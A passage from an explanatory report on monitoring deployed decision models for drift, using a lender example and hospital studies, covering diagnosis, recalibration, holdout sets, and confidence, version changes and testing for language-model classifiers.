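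Each step up in the limit roughly doubles the time between false alarms but adds only about a third of a week to the delay. Anytime-valid tests have a similar trade-off. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring* finds that the delay grows roughly in proportion to ln(1/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of a false alarm. Reducing that chance from 20% to 1% multiplies the delay by about 2.9. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) show in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* that their method detects more damaging changes sooner, because its delay is inversely related to the increase in the model's average loss.

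The lender should therefore set a separate limit for each check. An alert about an empty data field takes minutes to investigate, and missing a real fault could spoil every decision that day, so even one unusual hour may justify an alert. A shift in the mix of applicants takes longer to investigate and is often harmless, which justifies a higher limit. For loan defaults, the limit matters less than the wait for outcomes. Even a CUSUM that needs only three weeks of outcomes would raise an alert more than a year after the first affected loans were made.

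## Responding to an alarm

An alarm shows that a measurement has crossed a limit, but the right response depends on the cause. Suppose the lender's refusals jump from 20% to 60% of applications. New advertising may have brought in more people with high debt, in which case the scores are still right. Or half the applications may come through a web form that has started sending monthly income in the yearly income field, so the lender refuses all of them. The lender should therefore look for the cause before changing the model, starting with the checks that don't require outcomes.

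### Finding the cause

Staff should first check the data feed, which they can do by comparing what applicants submitted in 50 recent applications with what the model received. They will almost certainly see a fault that affects one application in ten, but they have only about a 40% chance of seeing one that affects one in a hundred, so they should also check whether the change that set off the alarm began on the day of a software release.

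*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives hospitals a checklist of possible causes. The supplement to this letter describes a model of deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when the hospital switched to record-keeping software that recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Researchers solved the problem by changing how the data entered the model. The supplement also cites insurance claims from more than 18 million US adults around the switch to a new system of diagnosis codes. One in six diagnostic categories immediately became at least 20% more or less common in the claims, with no matching change in people's health.

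Next, the lender can compare each input with the reference data separately for each branch, region and application channel. With the faulty form, incomes would look normal in the branches, but those entered online would be one-twelfth of their true value. If high debt has become more common only among applicants who came from one website, advertising is the more likely cause.

Neither check would reveal the closure of the region's largest employer. Detecting its effect requires labels, and the quickest labels for loans are early missed payments. In the reference data, three borrowers missed an early payment for every five who later defaulted. At that ratio, 800 loans to low-debt borrowers after the closure would produce about 53 missed payments within three months, instead of the usual 19. The sample should also include borrowers from groups that seem unaffected, or the lender can't tell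 whether missed payments have risen across all groups.

The lender can then compare default rates within each group. If they haven't changed, the drift is covariate shift. If the odds of default have risen by the same factor everywhere, label shift is a likely explanation. If they have risen in one group only, the lender is dealing with concept drift. Several of these can happen at once, and Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use a standard formula to separate their effects. If E is the error rate:

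total change = [E(new mix, old risks) − E(old mix, old risks)] + [E(new mix, new risks) − E(new mix, old risks)]

Suppose the debt-advice advertising and the employer's closure happen together. The lender's error rate rises from 20.8% to 46.0% because the mix of applicants changes, and then to 49.5% because more low-debt borrowers default. The change in mix accounts for 25.2 of the 28.7 points, but those errors are refusals of people who would have repaid, which the lender accepts as a consequence of its rule. The errors that need a response are the other 3.5 points, which are new defaults.

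An average can hide a large loss in one group, so Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, applies the same split to subgroups. The user chooses the smallest group and the smallest loss worth finding. SHIFT tests whether such a group exists, then tests which inputs could explain the loss. In one case, the researchers took a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whatever their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of patients.

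SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as an explanation for both covariate shift and changed outcomes. That combination can mean that an input's definition has changed, and the two hospitals had extracted the number differently. After the researchers corrected this, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any group. However, the study compared two hospitals rather than two periods at one hospital. The method also lists every input that the data haven't ruled out as an explanation, so a small sample may leave a long list.

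### The available responses

The responses below are ordered from the smallest change to the largest. Refitting means estimating new weights for the model's existing inputs, while retraining here means building a new version that may use different inputs or a different kind of model.

| Response | Data needed | Sign that it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the feed | Original records to compare with the model's inputs | Scores are still wrong when the inputs are right |
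| Adjust the intercept | About 100 to 200 recent cases of the rarer outcome | The slope is far from 1, or some groups are still miscalibrated |
| Adjust intercept and slope | The same or somewhat more, with a wide range of scores | Ranking has worsened, or errors differ between groups with the same score |
| Refit | At least ten positive cases per input | Cases with the same inputs differ for a reason the model can't take into account |
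| Retrain | Thousands of recent cases, and data on any new input | The new version does no better on later cases |
| Narrow the use | Enough labels to show where the system still works | Errors also rise among the remaining cases |
| Roll back | A stored earlier version and the inputs it expects | The trouble began before the latest release |
| Switch off | None | Staff can't handle the cases, or make worse decisions |

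The last three are the largest changes, but they can also be the fastest to make. A lender that finds forged payslips from one payroll program can send all payslips in that format to staff within the hour and diagnose the problem later.

### Correcting the scores

In the check on 1,000 completed loans, 8% of borrowers defaulted where the scores had predicted 5%, a gap of 0.50 on the logit scale. To correct the intercept, the lender adds 0.50 to the logit of every score. For an applicant with a score of 10%:

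logit(0.10) + 0.50 = −2.20 + 0.50 = −1.70, which is a probability of 15.5%

A score of 2% becomes 3.3%, and a score of 20% becomes 29.2%. With only 80 defaults, the correction has a standard error of about 0.12, so the applicant's real risk could plausibly be between 12.7% and 18.7%. Since that whole range is above the lender's 10% limit, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, show how much correcting a model's intercept can improve its scores. Their model predicts dangerous bulges in the heart arteries of children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. To help the model learn about this rare outcome, they had raised its share of the training data from 2.4% to 49%, which made the scores far too high. Observed cases were only 0.054 times the number predicted.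 Correcting the intercept brought this ratio to 1.00 and reduced the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022. The slope stayed at 0.94, because changing the intercept cannot affect it, and the highest scores were still too high. The researchers fitted the correction to the same children they tested it on, only 16 of whom had the outcome, so the ratio of 1.00 is weaker evidence than it appears.

If the scores are also too extreme or too close together, the lender can use the line it fitted to check calibration, replacing each score's logit with a + b × logit(p). With a = −0.2 and b = 0.8, a score of 2% rises to 3.5% and a score of 40% falls to 37.2%. This correction can't fix poor ranking, because the applicants stay in the same order as long as b is positive.

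Such corrections fail in the case of the employer's closure. Suppose the lender has approved some high-debt applicants at random and so knows the outcomes for both groups. Default rates are now 11% for low debt and 12% for high debt. An intercept correction that matches the overall rate gives the low-debt group a score of 8.3% and the high-debt group 22.8%, so the lender keeps lending to low-debt applicants at a loss. Adjusting the slope b as well would match both groups, but b would be 0.08, which means the old scores are now almost useless for predicting who will default.

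Refitting wouldn't help either, because debt is this model's only input. The lender needs to add the applicant's employer as a second input. If a fifth of low-debt applicants worked for the closed firm and 39% of them default, the rate among the others is still 4%, and the lender can safely keep lending to them.

Updates that refit more variables need more data. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, planned an update of T-MACS, which estimates the chance that a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. They needed at least 170 heart attacks, or about 2,460 patients, based on the rule of ten positive cases per variable plus some margin. Under the same rule, a lender refitting 20 inputs would need 200 defaults, the same number needed for a precise calibration curve. Collecting them would take more than a year.

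The closed test procedure is a formal way to choose how much to update a model, and Jenkins and colleagues suggest building it into systems that update regularly. An analyst compares a full refit with the unchanged model, then with an intercept correction, then with an intercept and slope correction, and keeps the first of these that fits about as well as the refit. With small samples, this tends to lead to light corrections, though Jenkins and colleagues note that it can still lead to a full refit.

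### When retraining makes things worse

Retraining can improve a model's average performance and still harm some people. Singh and colleagues moved a model from Nebraska to Louisiana to predict who has public health insurance. Retraining it for everyone raised the overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.730, but the retrained model's AUC in one subgroup was 0.418, worse than random guessing. A targeted update, which changed the model only for the affected group and used only demographic inputs, had an AUC of 0.748 overall and 0.664 in that subgroup.

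The contrast is probably exaggerated, since the researchers chose the subgroup because the retrained model did poorly on it. The intervals are also wide, at 0.246 to 0.592 for full retraining and 0.468 to 0.836 for the targeted update. Still, the lender should compare any new version with the old one, group by group, before releasing it.

Recent unlabelled cases are a poor substitute for labelled ones. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, adding 1,500 recent unlabelled patients to a sepsis model's training data made little difference to the number of cases it missed.

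A safe release also requires testing the new version on cases later than any in the training data. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model in a new setting without showing staff its output, and the same precaution suits a new version. Once the new version is in service, the lender has to reset its monitors, because alarms that compare the new scores with the old model's reference data would go off immediately.

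### Models that updated themselves

A hospital can automate the lighter corrections. Levy, Coppa and colleagues tested this in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022), using data from 34,912 COVID-19 patients at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York. They built models of 28-day survival using data from patients admitted in the first weeks of the pandemic, then applied them to 25,677 patients admitted between April 2020 and April 2022. Survival rose from 77.0% in the early patients to 89.1% in the later ones, so an unchanged model overestimated the later patients' risk of death.

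The program checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients whose 28 days had passed, and repeated the check each time this window moved forward by 500 patients, about every two weeks on average. It measured the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average gap between the predicted risk and a smoothed curve of actual outcomes, and updated the model whenever the gap exceeded three percentage points. The table gives the results over all the later patients for the hospital's own survival calculator and for boosted decision trees, a machine-learning model.

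| Update | Calculator, ICI | Calculator, AUC | Boosted trees, ICI | Boosted trees, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.758 | 0.109 | 0.762 |
| Intercept | 0.021 | 0.753 | 0.015 | 0.759 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.755 | 0.016 | 0.759 |
| Refit with the same inputs | 0.014 | 0.749 | 0.015 | 0.749 |
| Refit with inputs chosen again | 0.019 | 0.758 | 0.017 | 0.736 |

Changing only the intercept removed more than four fifths of the calibration error in both models. More extensive updates added little, and choosing new inputs made the boosted trees somewhat worse at ranking patients, perhaps because the update used only 2,000 patients, compared with 7,346 in the original training data. Levy and colleagues chose to correct the intercept and slope for the calculator and the intercept alone for the trees. When they weighed correctly identified patients against false alarms, using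 the unchanged models would have done more harm than good over a wide range of risk thresholds, whereas the updated models were generally beneficial.

The study is good evidence that light, frequent corrections can work when outcomes arrive within a month and the main change is in the overall level of risk. A lender that waits a year for outcomes would always be correcting for economic conditions a year out of date. The study replayed recorded data rather than running the updates live. The researchers also tuned the window and the three-point limit, which a hospital could hardly do with confidence at the start of an epidemic.

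Some systems update after every case, gradually giving less weight to old ones. Levy and colleagues tried a similar method, which updated a logistic regression at every step whether or not the limit had been crossed. Its ICI was 0.024, compared with 0.015 for correcting the intercept and slope only when needed. Jenkins and colleagues point out that each version of a constantly updated model can be tested on only the next case, and that a patient whose condition hasn't changed may get a different risk from one day to the next. Patients and members of the public consulted by Reynard and colleagues wanted people to oversee such updates at first. The team therefore planned quarterly updates and meetings for a year before letting the model update after every patient.

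### Switching off the sepsis alerts at Michigan

Sometimes there is no time to collect outcomes. Finlayson and colleagues report that the clinical AI committee at the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. According to Wong and colleagues, the hospital deactivated the model between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

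Nurses raised the alarm there. Calling the alerts "spurious" may overstate what is known about their accuracy. Wong and colleagues argue that even accurate alerts might have been unsuitable, because hospitals had designed their sepsis response for bacterial infection. If so, recalibration would not have been enough. Lower scores would have produced fewer alerts, but each one would still have triggered a procedure meant for a different illness.

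Switching off the sepsis model was also easier to justify because, as Wong and colleagues note, no sepsis warning system had been shown to improve patients' outcomes reliably, and staff could still diagnose sepsis themselves. The lender would find it harder to switch off its model, because somebody would still have to decide 1,000 applications a month. It should settle in advance who may switch the model off, at any hour, and whether loan officers or a simpler rule will take over.

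### When success looks like failure

An alarm can also go off because a system is working as intended, as in the earlier example of sepsis cases that early treatment prevented. Suppose a model estimates a 40% risk of a dangerous complication for each of 100 patients, and treatment prompted by these scores prevents half of the complications. The monitor then records 20 complications instead of the predicted 40.

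If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version estimates similar patients' risk at 20%. If the treatment threshold is 30%, doctors stop treating them, and 40 in every 100 have the complication. The next retraining raises the scores to 40% again, treatment resumes, and the cycle repeats. In every second period, 20 in every 100 of these patients have a complication that the original model would have helped to prevent.

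The scores may instead settle at a level that looks accurate but is still harmful. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, a score of 30% could lead to a mild treatment that leaves the risk at exactly 30%. The score would pass a calibration check even though the person needed more treatment. Automatic updates can have the same problem. Northwell's triage teams used the survival calculator extensively, so decisions based on its scores may have caused some of the improvement in survival that the program corrected for.

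One remedy is to use records of who received treatment to calculate what would have happened without it. If treatment prevents half of the events, 20 observed events imply 20 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 40, without treatment. This method doesn't withhold treatment from anyone, but it depends on knowing how effective the treatment is. If treatment prevents only a third of the events, the true figure is 30. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that the effect may be impractical to measure and that records may not show that anyone intervened. Learning only from patients who were scored but not treated isn't enough either, because doctors will mostly have left untreated those who seemed to be at low risk.

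### Holdout sets and what they cost

As a remedy, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues favour a holdout set, a random group of people for whom the hospital calculates no score. Their example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. A score helps doctors decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but has slight risks of its own. Women in the holdout set would get the best care available without the score, including aspirin if their doctor thought it wise. The hospital would then build the next version of the score from their outcomes alone.

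As *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains, the new version then predicts the risk under typical care, which a doctor needs to know before deciding whether to do more. The random split also works like a clinical trial, because any difference in outcomes between the two groups shows the effect of using the scores.

People in the holdout lose the benefit of the score, which *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) identifies as the main problem with this approach. Suppose 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have a 40% risk of a complication under usual care, and treatment prompted by the score halves that risk. A random holdout of 1,000 patients would include about 100 of these high-risk patients, and 20 of them would suffer a complication that the score would have prevented. Naive retraining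 that left all 1,000 high-risk patients untreated would cause 200 such complications.

A smaller holdout does less harm but gives less information. With 200 people, only about 20 would be at high risk, and the extra complications would fall to four. But the 95% interval for the risk in that group would run from roughly 19% to 61%, so the hospital could hardly tell a 40% risk from a 20% risk. With 1,000 people, the interval would be about 30% to 50%.

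Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total cost of the best holdout strategy for a population of N people grows in proportion to N to the power of 2/3. With eight times as many people, the total cost would be four times as high and the cost per person would be half. The cost per person of a lasting bias in the model does not fall as the population grows. They conclude that refusing to hold anyone out can be the less ethical choice. The argument is strongest for a large health system whose model drifts, and much weaker for a small clinic, or where a missed warning could be fatal and doctors rarely spot the danger themselves. Doctors who have used the scores for years may also have learned from them whom to treat, and the care of people in the holdout set would then no longer show what happens without a model.

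For the lender, randomly approved loans do a similar job, and the cost is mostly money.

### How much of this work is automatic

People still do most of the investigating and repairing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, the November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, covers 94 sources. Of the 78 that present an approach or tool, nine evaluate it in live production, 24 test it on stored data or in controlled settings, and 45 give no formal evaluation. 42 of these 45 come from outside the academic literature, and many are the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. Some companies may have tested their tools without publishing the results, but buyers can't rely on tests they haven't seen.

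Detection and alerting are largely automatic in the systems reviewed, but finding the cause is mostly manual. The most commonly reported difficulty was locating a fault among connected components, which 31 sources mentioned, while 30 mentioned gaps in skills or unclear responsibilities. No source monitored the whole chain from incoming data to the effect on the business, so an engineer who sees the lender's scores change may have no record of what changed upstream.

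The automated responses the review found mainly either blocked unacceptable output or retrained the model. Both usually carry out a preset action without establishing the cause of the alarm. Automatic retraining would suit gradual drift when labels are prompt and complete, but the model would also learn from data corrupted by the lender's faulty web form, or from the outcomes of patients whom a hospital had successfully treated.

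Naveed and colleagues propose a catalogue that matches each diagnosed cause to a suitable action. Software would at first only recommend the action, then carry it out with a person's approval, and act alone only after it had proved reliable. They also recommend introducing faults to test the whole process. The lender could rename the debt field in a test copy of its system and check how long staff take to find the fault, whether they choose the right repair, and whether the scores return to normal.

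## Decision systems built on language models

The lender trained its loan and payslip models on its own past cases. For other work, it could rent a general language model from a provider and describe the task in words. Suppose 1,000 borrowers write to the lender each week. In its prompt, the instructions sent with every message, the lender tells the model to answer A if the borrower may be unable to pay and B otherwise. Staff phone the borrowers marked A the same day and answer the rest within a week. An insurer could classify claims the same way, and an employer could screen job applications.

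The lender can't inspect this model's training data, and the provider can change the model at any time. The model answers in text, without a confidence score. It can also give different answers to the same message on different occasions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives this as one reason to monitor such systems after release. But label delay is much less of a problem, because a member of staff can read a message and decide the right answer in a minute or two, whereas the outcome of a loan takes a year to learn.

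### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single token, the lender can turn the probabilities of the two answers into a score:

score for A = P(A) ÷ [P(A) + P(B)]

If A has a probability of 75%, B has 15%, and the other 10% belongs to tokens that aren't valid answers, the score for A is 75/90, or about 83%. For longer answers, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) averages the log probabilities of all the tokens, but this average may reflect the wording more than the decision.

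The method needs no extra requests, but many providers don't return the probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, got them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. (An endpoint is an address where a provider serves a particular model.)

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining, when it had only learned to predict text. They were less so after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in six newer models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On multiple-choice exam questions, the post-trained versions were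 more accurate, but their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 22 percentage points, compared with 6 before post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem partly to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

Tao and colleagues found instead that Qwen3's calibration improved with post-training. The results may conflict because Tao and colleagues averaged over a whole written response, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the probability of the answer letter. The lender's task is closer to the second method, so the lender should expect overconfidence until its own data show otherwise.

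### Asking the model for a number

The lender can also ask the model to include a probability from 0 to 100 with its answer. This adds a few tokens and works with any provider. But the number is generated text too, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right.

The quality of confidence scores varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite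 was last with 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these gaps don't reflect calibration alone. Still, a lender that switches to a smaller model from the same family to save money should recheck the confidence scores.

Stated confidence also falls too little when the work gets harder. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, which on average stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The models were underconfident on easy science questions but badly overconfident on hard tasks. In the hardest version of a task about predicting a person's age at death, they stated 34.2% confidence but had a 9.6% chance of being right. Models that reason before answering did better on this task, with an average ECE of 3.7 points, compared to 15.0 for ordinary chat models. If borrowers' messages became harder to classify,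 the lender's confidence scores would probably fall less than its accuracy.

The confidence that small models state may give almost no information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models' stated confidence can still help rank problems by how likely the model is to solve them, even when the problems are very hard. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates had an AUC of 0.714, although the study included only problems that the model had given at least a 50% chance.

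Asking a model to rate its answer in a second request, with the answer placed in the user's message, can reduce overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for it. Placing the answer in the user's message lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 10 to 26 points.

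Another option is to have a second model rate the hedging in a written answer, such as "probably" or "might". Across 80 models, Tao and colleagues found that these ratings were better calibrated than token probabilities or the confidence numbers that models stated, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Part of the advantage for small models was accidental, because the second model rated badly formatted answers as uncertain and many of those happened to be wrong.

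### Agreement among repeated answers

The lender can send the same message ten times, with the model's randomness setting above zero, and use 90% as the score if the answer is A nine times. This multiplies the cost by ten. With only ten answers, the standard error near 90% is about nine percentage points, so the lender could not reliably apply a 95% cut-off for deferral to the score.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that agreement in meaning among a model's repeated answers was well calibrated in pretrained models, even small ones, but that post-training or step-by-step reasoning about mathematics could break this calibration. Most models that a lender can rent have gone through post-training. Agreement also misses errors that a model makes every time, such as always misreading "I'm between jobs" as routine, because all its answers will be wrong in the same way.

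*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* trained Gemma 3 4B to state in a single answer how often its answers to the same question would agree, so that the question would not have to be asked repeatedly. The preregistered version failed, and only a later, unplanned version succeeded.

### A separately trained estimator

The lender can instead train a small estimator to predict whether the language model's answer is right. Staff label perhaps 1,000 messages, and the estimator learns from features such as the token probability, the stated number and message length. The simplest estimator is the line a + b × logit(p) from the section on responding to alarms. If the lender runs an open-weight language model on its own computers, the estimator can also use that model's internal activations.

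Confidence scores can sometimes be corrected without labeled data. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a pretrained model, Gemma 3 12B, to correct GPT-4o's confidence, which reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. An average error of seven points is still too large for a lender that defers decisions when confidence is below 95%.

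| Method | Requests per message | Also needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | A provider that returns them | Often overconfident after post-training |
| Stated number | 1 or 2 | Nothing | Falls too little on hard cases |
| Agreement | About 10 | Nothing | Misses errors the model always repeats |
| Trained estimator | 1 | Usually labelled messages | Needs refitting when the model or prompt changes |

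Since labels are cheap here, the lender can try several methods on the same few hundred messages and keep whichever works best.

### More things that can drift

Borrowers' messages can drift like any other input. After a large employer closes, more people will write about losing their jobs, and some will raise questions that the prompt doesn't cover. But the lender's answers can also change when the messages stay the same.

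One cause of drift is an edit to the prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line the company added to its programming tool's prompt in April 2026 to keep responses short. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. After users complained, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days after releasing it. Rewording a question can also change a model's answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to a question's phrasing than the pretrained version.

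Many systems also use retrieval, which means they search a collection of documents and add the most relevant passages to the prompt. If the lender's new hardship policy gives borrowers two months to catch up instead of one, the right answer to an old message may change. If the search keeps finding the old policy, the model will follow the wrong rule. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* recommends checking the retrieved passages separately from the answer. Otherwise, staff can't tell whether the model received the wrong text or misused the right text.

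### How ChatGPT changed in 2023

The provider can also change the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of the two models behind ChatGPT on the same tasks. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite numbers identified correctly | 84.0% | 51.1% |
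| Programs that passed their tests as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed after removal of non-code text | 52% | 70% |
| Medical exam questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Yes-or-no answers in the requested format | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The older model, GPT-3.5, improved on prime numbers, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The first version of the paper attracted wide attention and was justifiably criticized for testing only prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the result as a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could really do the task. The table comes from a revised version of the paper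 that includes composites, and the March figure of 84.0% suggests some real ability. However, Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so more than half were probably even, while the critics left out every number with a factor below 30.

The critics also objected that the first version of the study counted a program as a failure if the model had added formatting marks around it. When those marks were removed, the June model was better at programming than the March one. The critics concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had become less capable.

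That distinction matters less to a business that relies on the output, as the critics acknowledged. In the format test, the June version put its answers in square brackets as instructed but capitalised them. Software that looks for "[yes]" would miss every "[Yes]", and the lender could treat every borrower in difficulty as routine.

Chen and colleagues compared two model versions with different names. Their study is good evidence of how an upgrade can change a model's behavior, but it doesn't show that a provider changed a model without telling its customers.

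### Changes behind an unchanged name

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* provides better evidence on that question. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour, for more than four months in all, and compared the average log probabilities of the reply's first token. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Nearly all involved open-weight models, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two providers declined to give details and two others didn't reply, so the changes remain unconfirmed.

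Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect model changes from the output text alone. They search for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can then settle the tie. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

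Changes can also be accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in August and September 2025 that made some of its models' answers worse. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a different purpose. The company's evaluations missed the problem, and it found the problem through users' complaints.

### Pinned versions and fixed test cases

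The simplest protection is to pin the version by requesting a dated release of the model instead of the latest one. This prevents surprise upgrades if the provider leaves that release unchanged as promised, but it doesn't prevent faults like Anthropic's. Pinning also works only until the provider retires the release. In 2023, OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. The lender should treat each forced upgrade as a new model and test it before switching. It should also record the model, prompt and documents used for each decision.

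The lender can detect other changes by keeping a fixed set of messages with answers that staff have agreed on, and rerunning it every week and before every planned change. In an early example of this approach, *ChatLog* (2023) reran the same questions on ChatGPT daily and monthly. At the price used in *Log Probability Tracking*, $3 per million input tokens, running 400 messages of 500 tokens each week would cost about $31 a year, plus a little for the answers. The "x" test costs about 14 cents a year even when run hourly. It can't show whether a change does any harm, but the lender can use it to decide when to rerun the full set.

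### Are 12 more errors just noise?

Suppose the model got 92% of the 400 fixed cases right last month and gets 89% right this week. Correct answers have fallen from 368 to 356, so there are 12 more errors. If these were two separate samples of 400 messages, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.92 × 0.08/400 + 0.89 × 0.11/400) = 2.1 percentage points

A fall of three points is only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be luck. But the messages are the same both times, so the lender can ignore every case with an unchanged result. Let b be the number of cases that went from right to wrong, and c the number that went from wrong to right. Here b − c = 12. If the system is no worse than before and only random variation is at work, each changed case is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. When b is larger than c, the probability of a split at least this uneven,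 in either direction, is:

p = 2 × Σₖ₌₀ᶜ C(b + c, k) ÷ 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ

C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from the b + c that changed. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. The same 12 extra errors can give very different results:

| Right before, wrong now | Wrong before, right now | Cases changed | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 0.05% |
| 14 | 2 | 16 | 0.4% |
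| 22 | 10 | 32 | 5% |
| 30 | 18 | 48 | 11% |

With 14 new errors and two corrections, the lender can be fairly sure that the system has got worse on these messages. It can't be with 30 new errors and 18 corrections, but it shouldn't conclude that nothing is wrong, because its best estimate is still a three-point fall. With three times as many test cases and the same proportions, the split would be 90 to 54, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.3% of the time.

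The last row is realistic. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some answers also change between runs of the same model. When Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. On the lender's 400 cases, those rates would mean about 11 and 28 changed answers. The lender should run its own unchanged system twice to learn how many changed answers are normal.

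Staff should also read the changed cases. If most of the 14 new errors involve Spanish messages, that is a much better lead than the p-value. The lender shouldn't use the fixed cases to improve its prompt, because the prompt would then suit those cases better than new ones. Weekly testing needs a stricter limit than 5%, for the reasons in the section on alarms.

### Drift in the messages

To detect when borrowers start writing about something new, which a fixed set can't show, the lender can use an embedding model. This turns each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. The lender can then compare recent lists with reference ones using maximum mean discrepancy, or train a classifier to separate old messages from new.

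Unlike the application forms, borrowers' messages would probably show that the region's largest employer had closed. The 50 messages that the classifier ranked as most typical of the new period might well name the company. The same test could also raise an alert because a phone app had started adding "Sent from my phone" to every message. If the lender switches embedding models, it must convert the reference messages again with the new model, or every new message will look unusual.

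The lender still needs staff to label a random sample of recent messages, perhaps 50 a week, to learn whether the answers are right. It can track the errors on a control chart.

### A second model as judge

The lender can check more answers than staff can read by giving a second language model the message, the first model's answer and a set of rules, and asking whether the answer is right. This adds about one request per message. If both models are the same, the second may repeat the first's mistakes. The evidence that such checks work in practice is weak. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* found that the literature on monitoring generative AI consists mostly of non-academic sources and vendors' claims. US guidance on banks' models offers limited help because it excludes generative AI.

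A judge makes errors too, so the lender has to correct the share of answers it flags, just as the hospital estimated its pneumonia rate from X-ray flags. Suppose the judge flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If it flags 11% of all answers, then:

error rate = (0.11 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 8%

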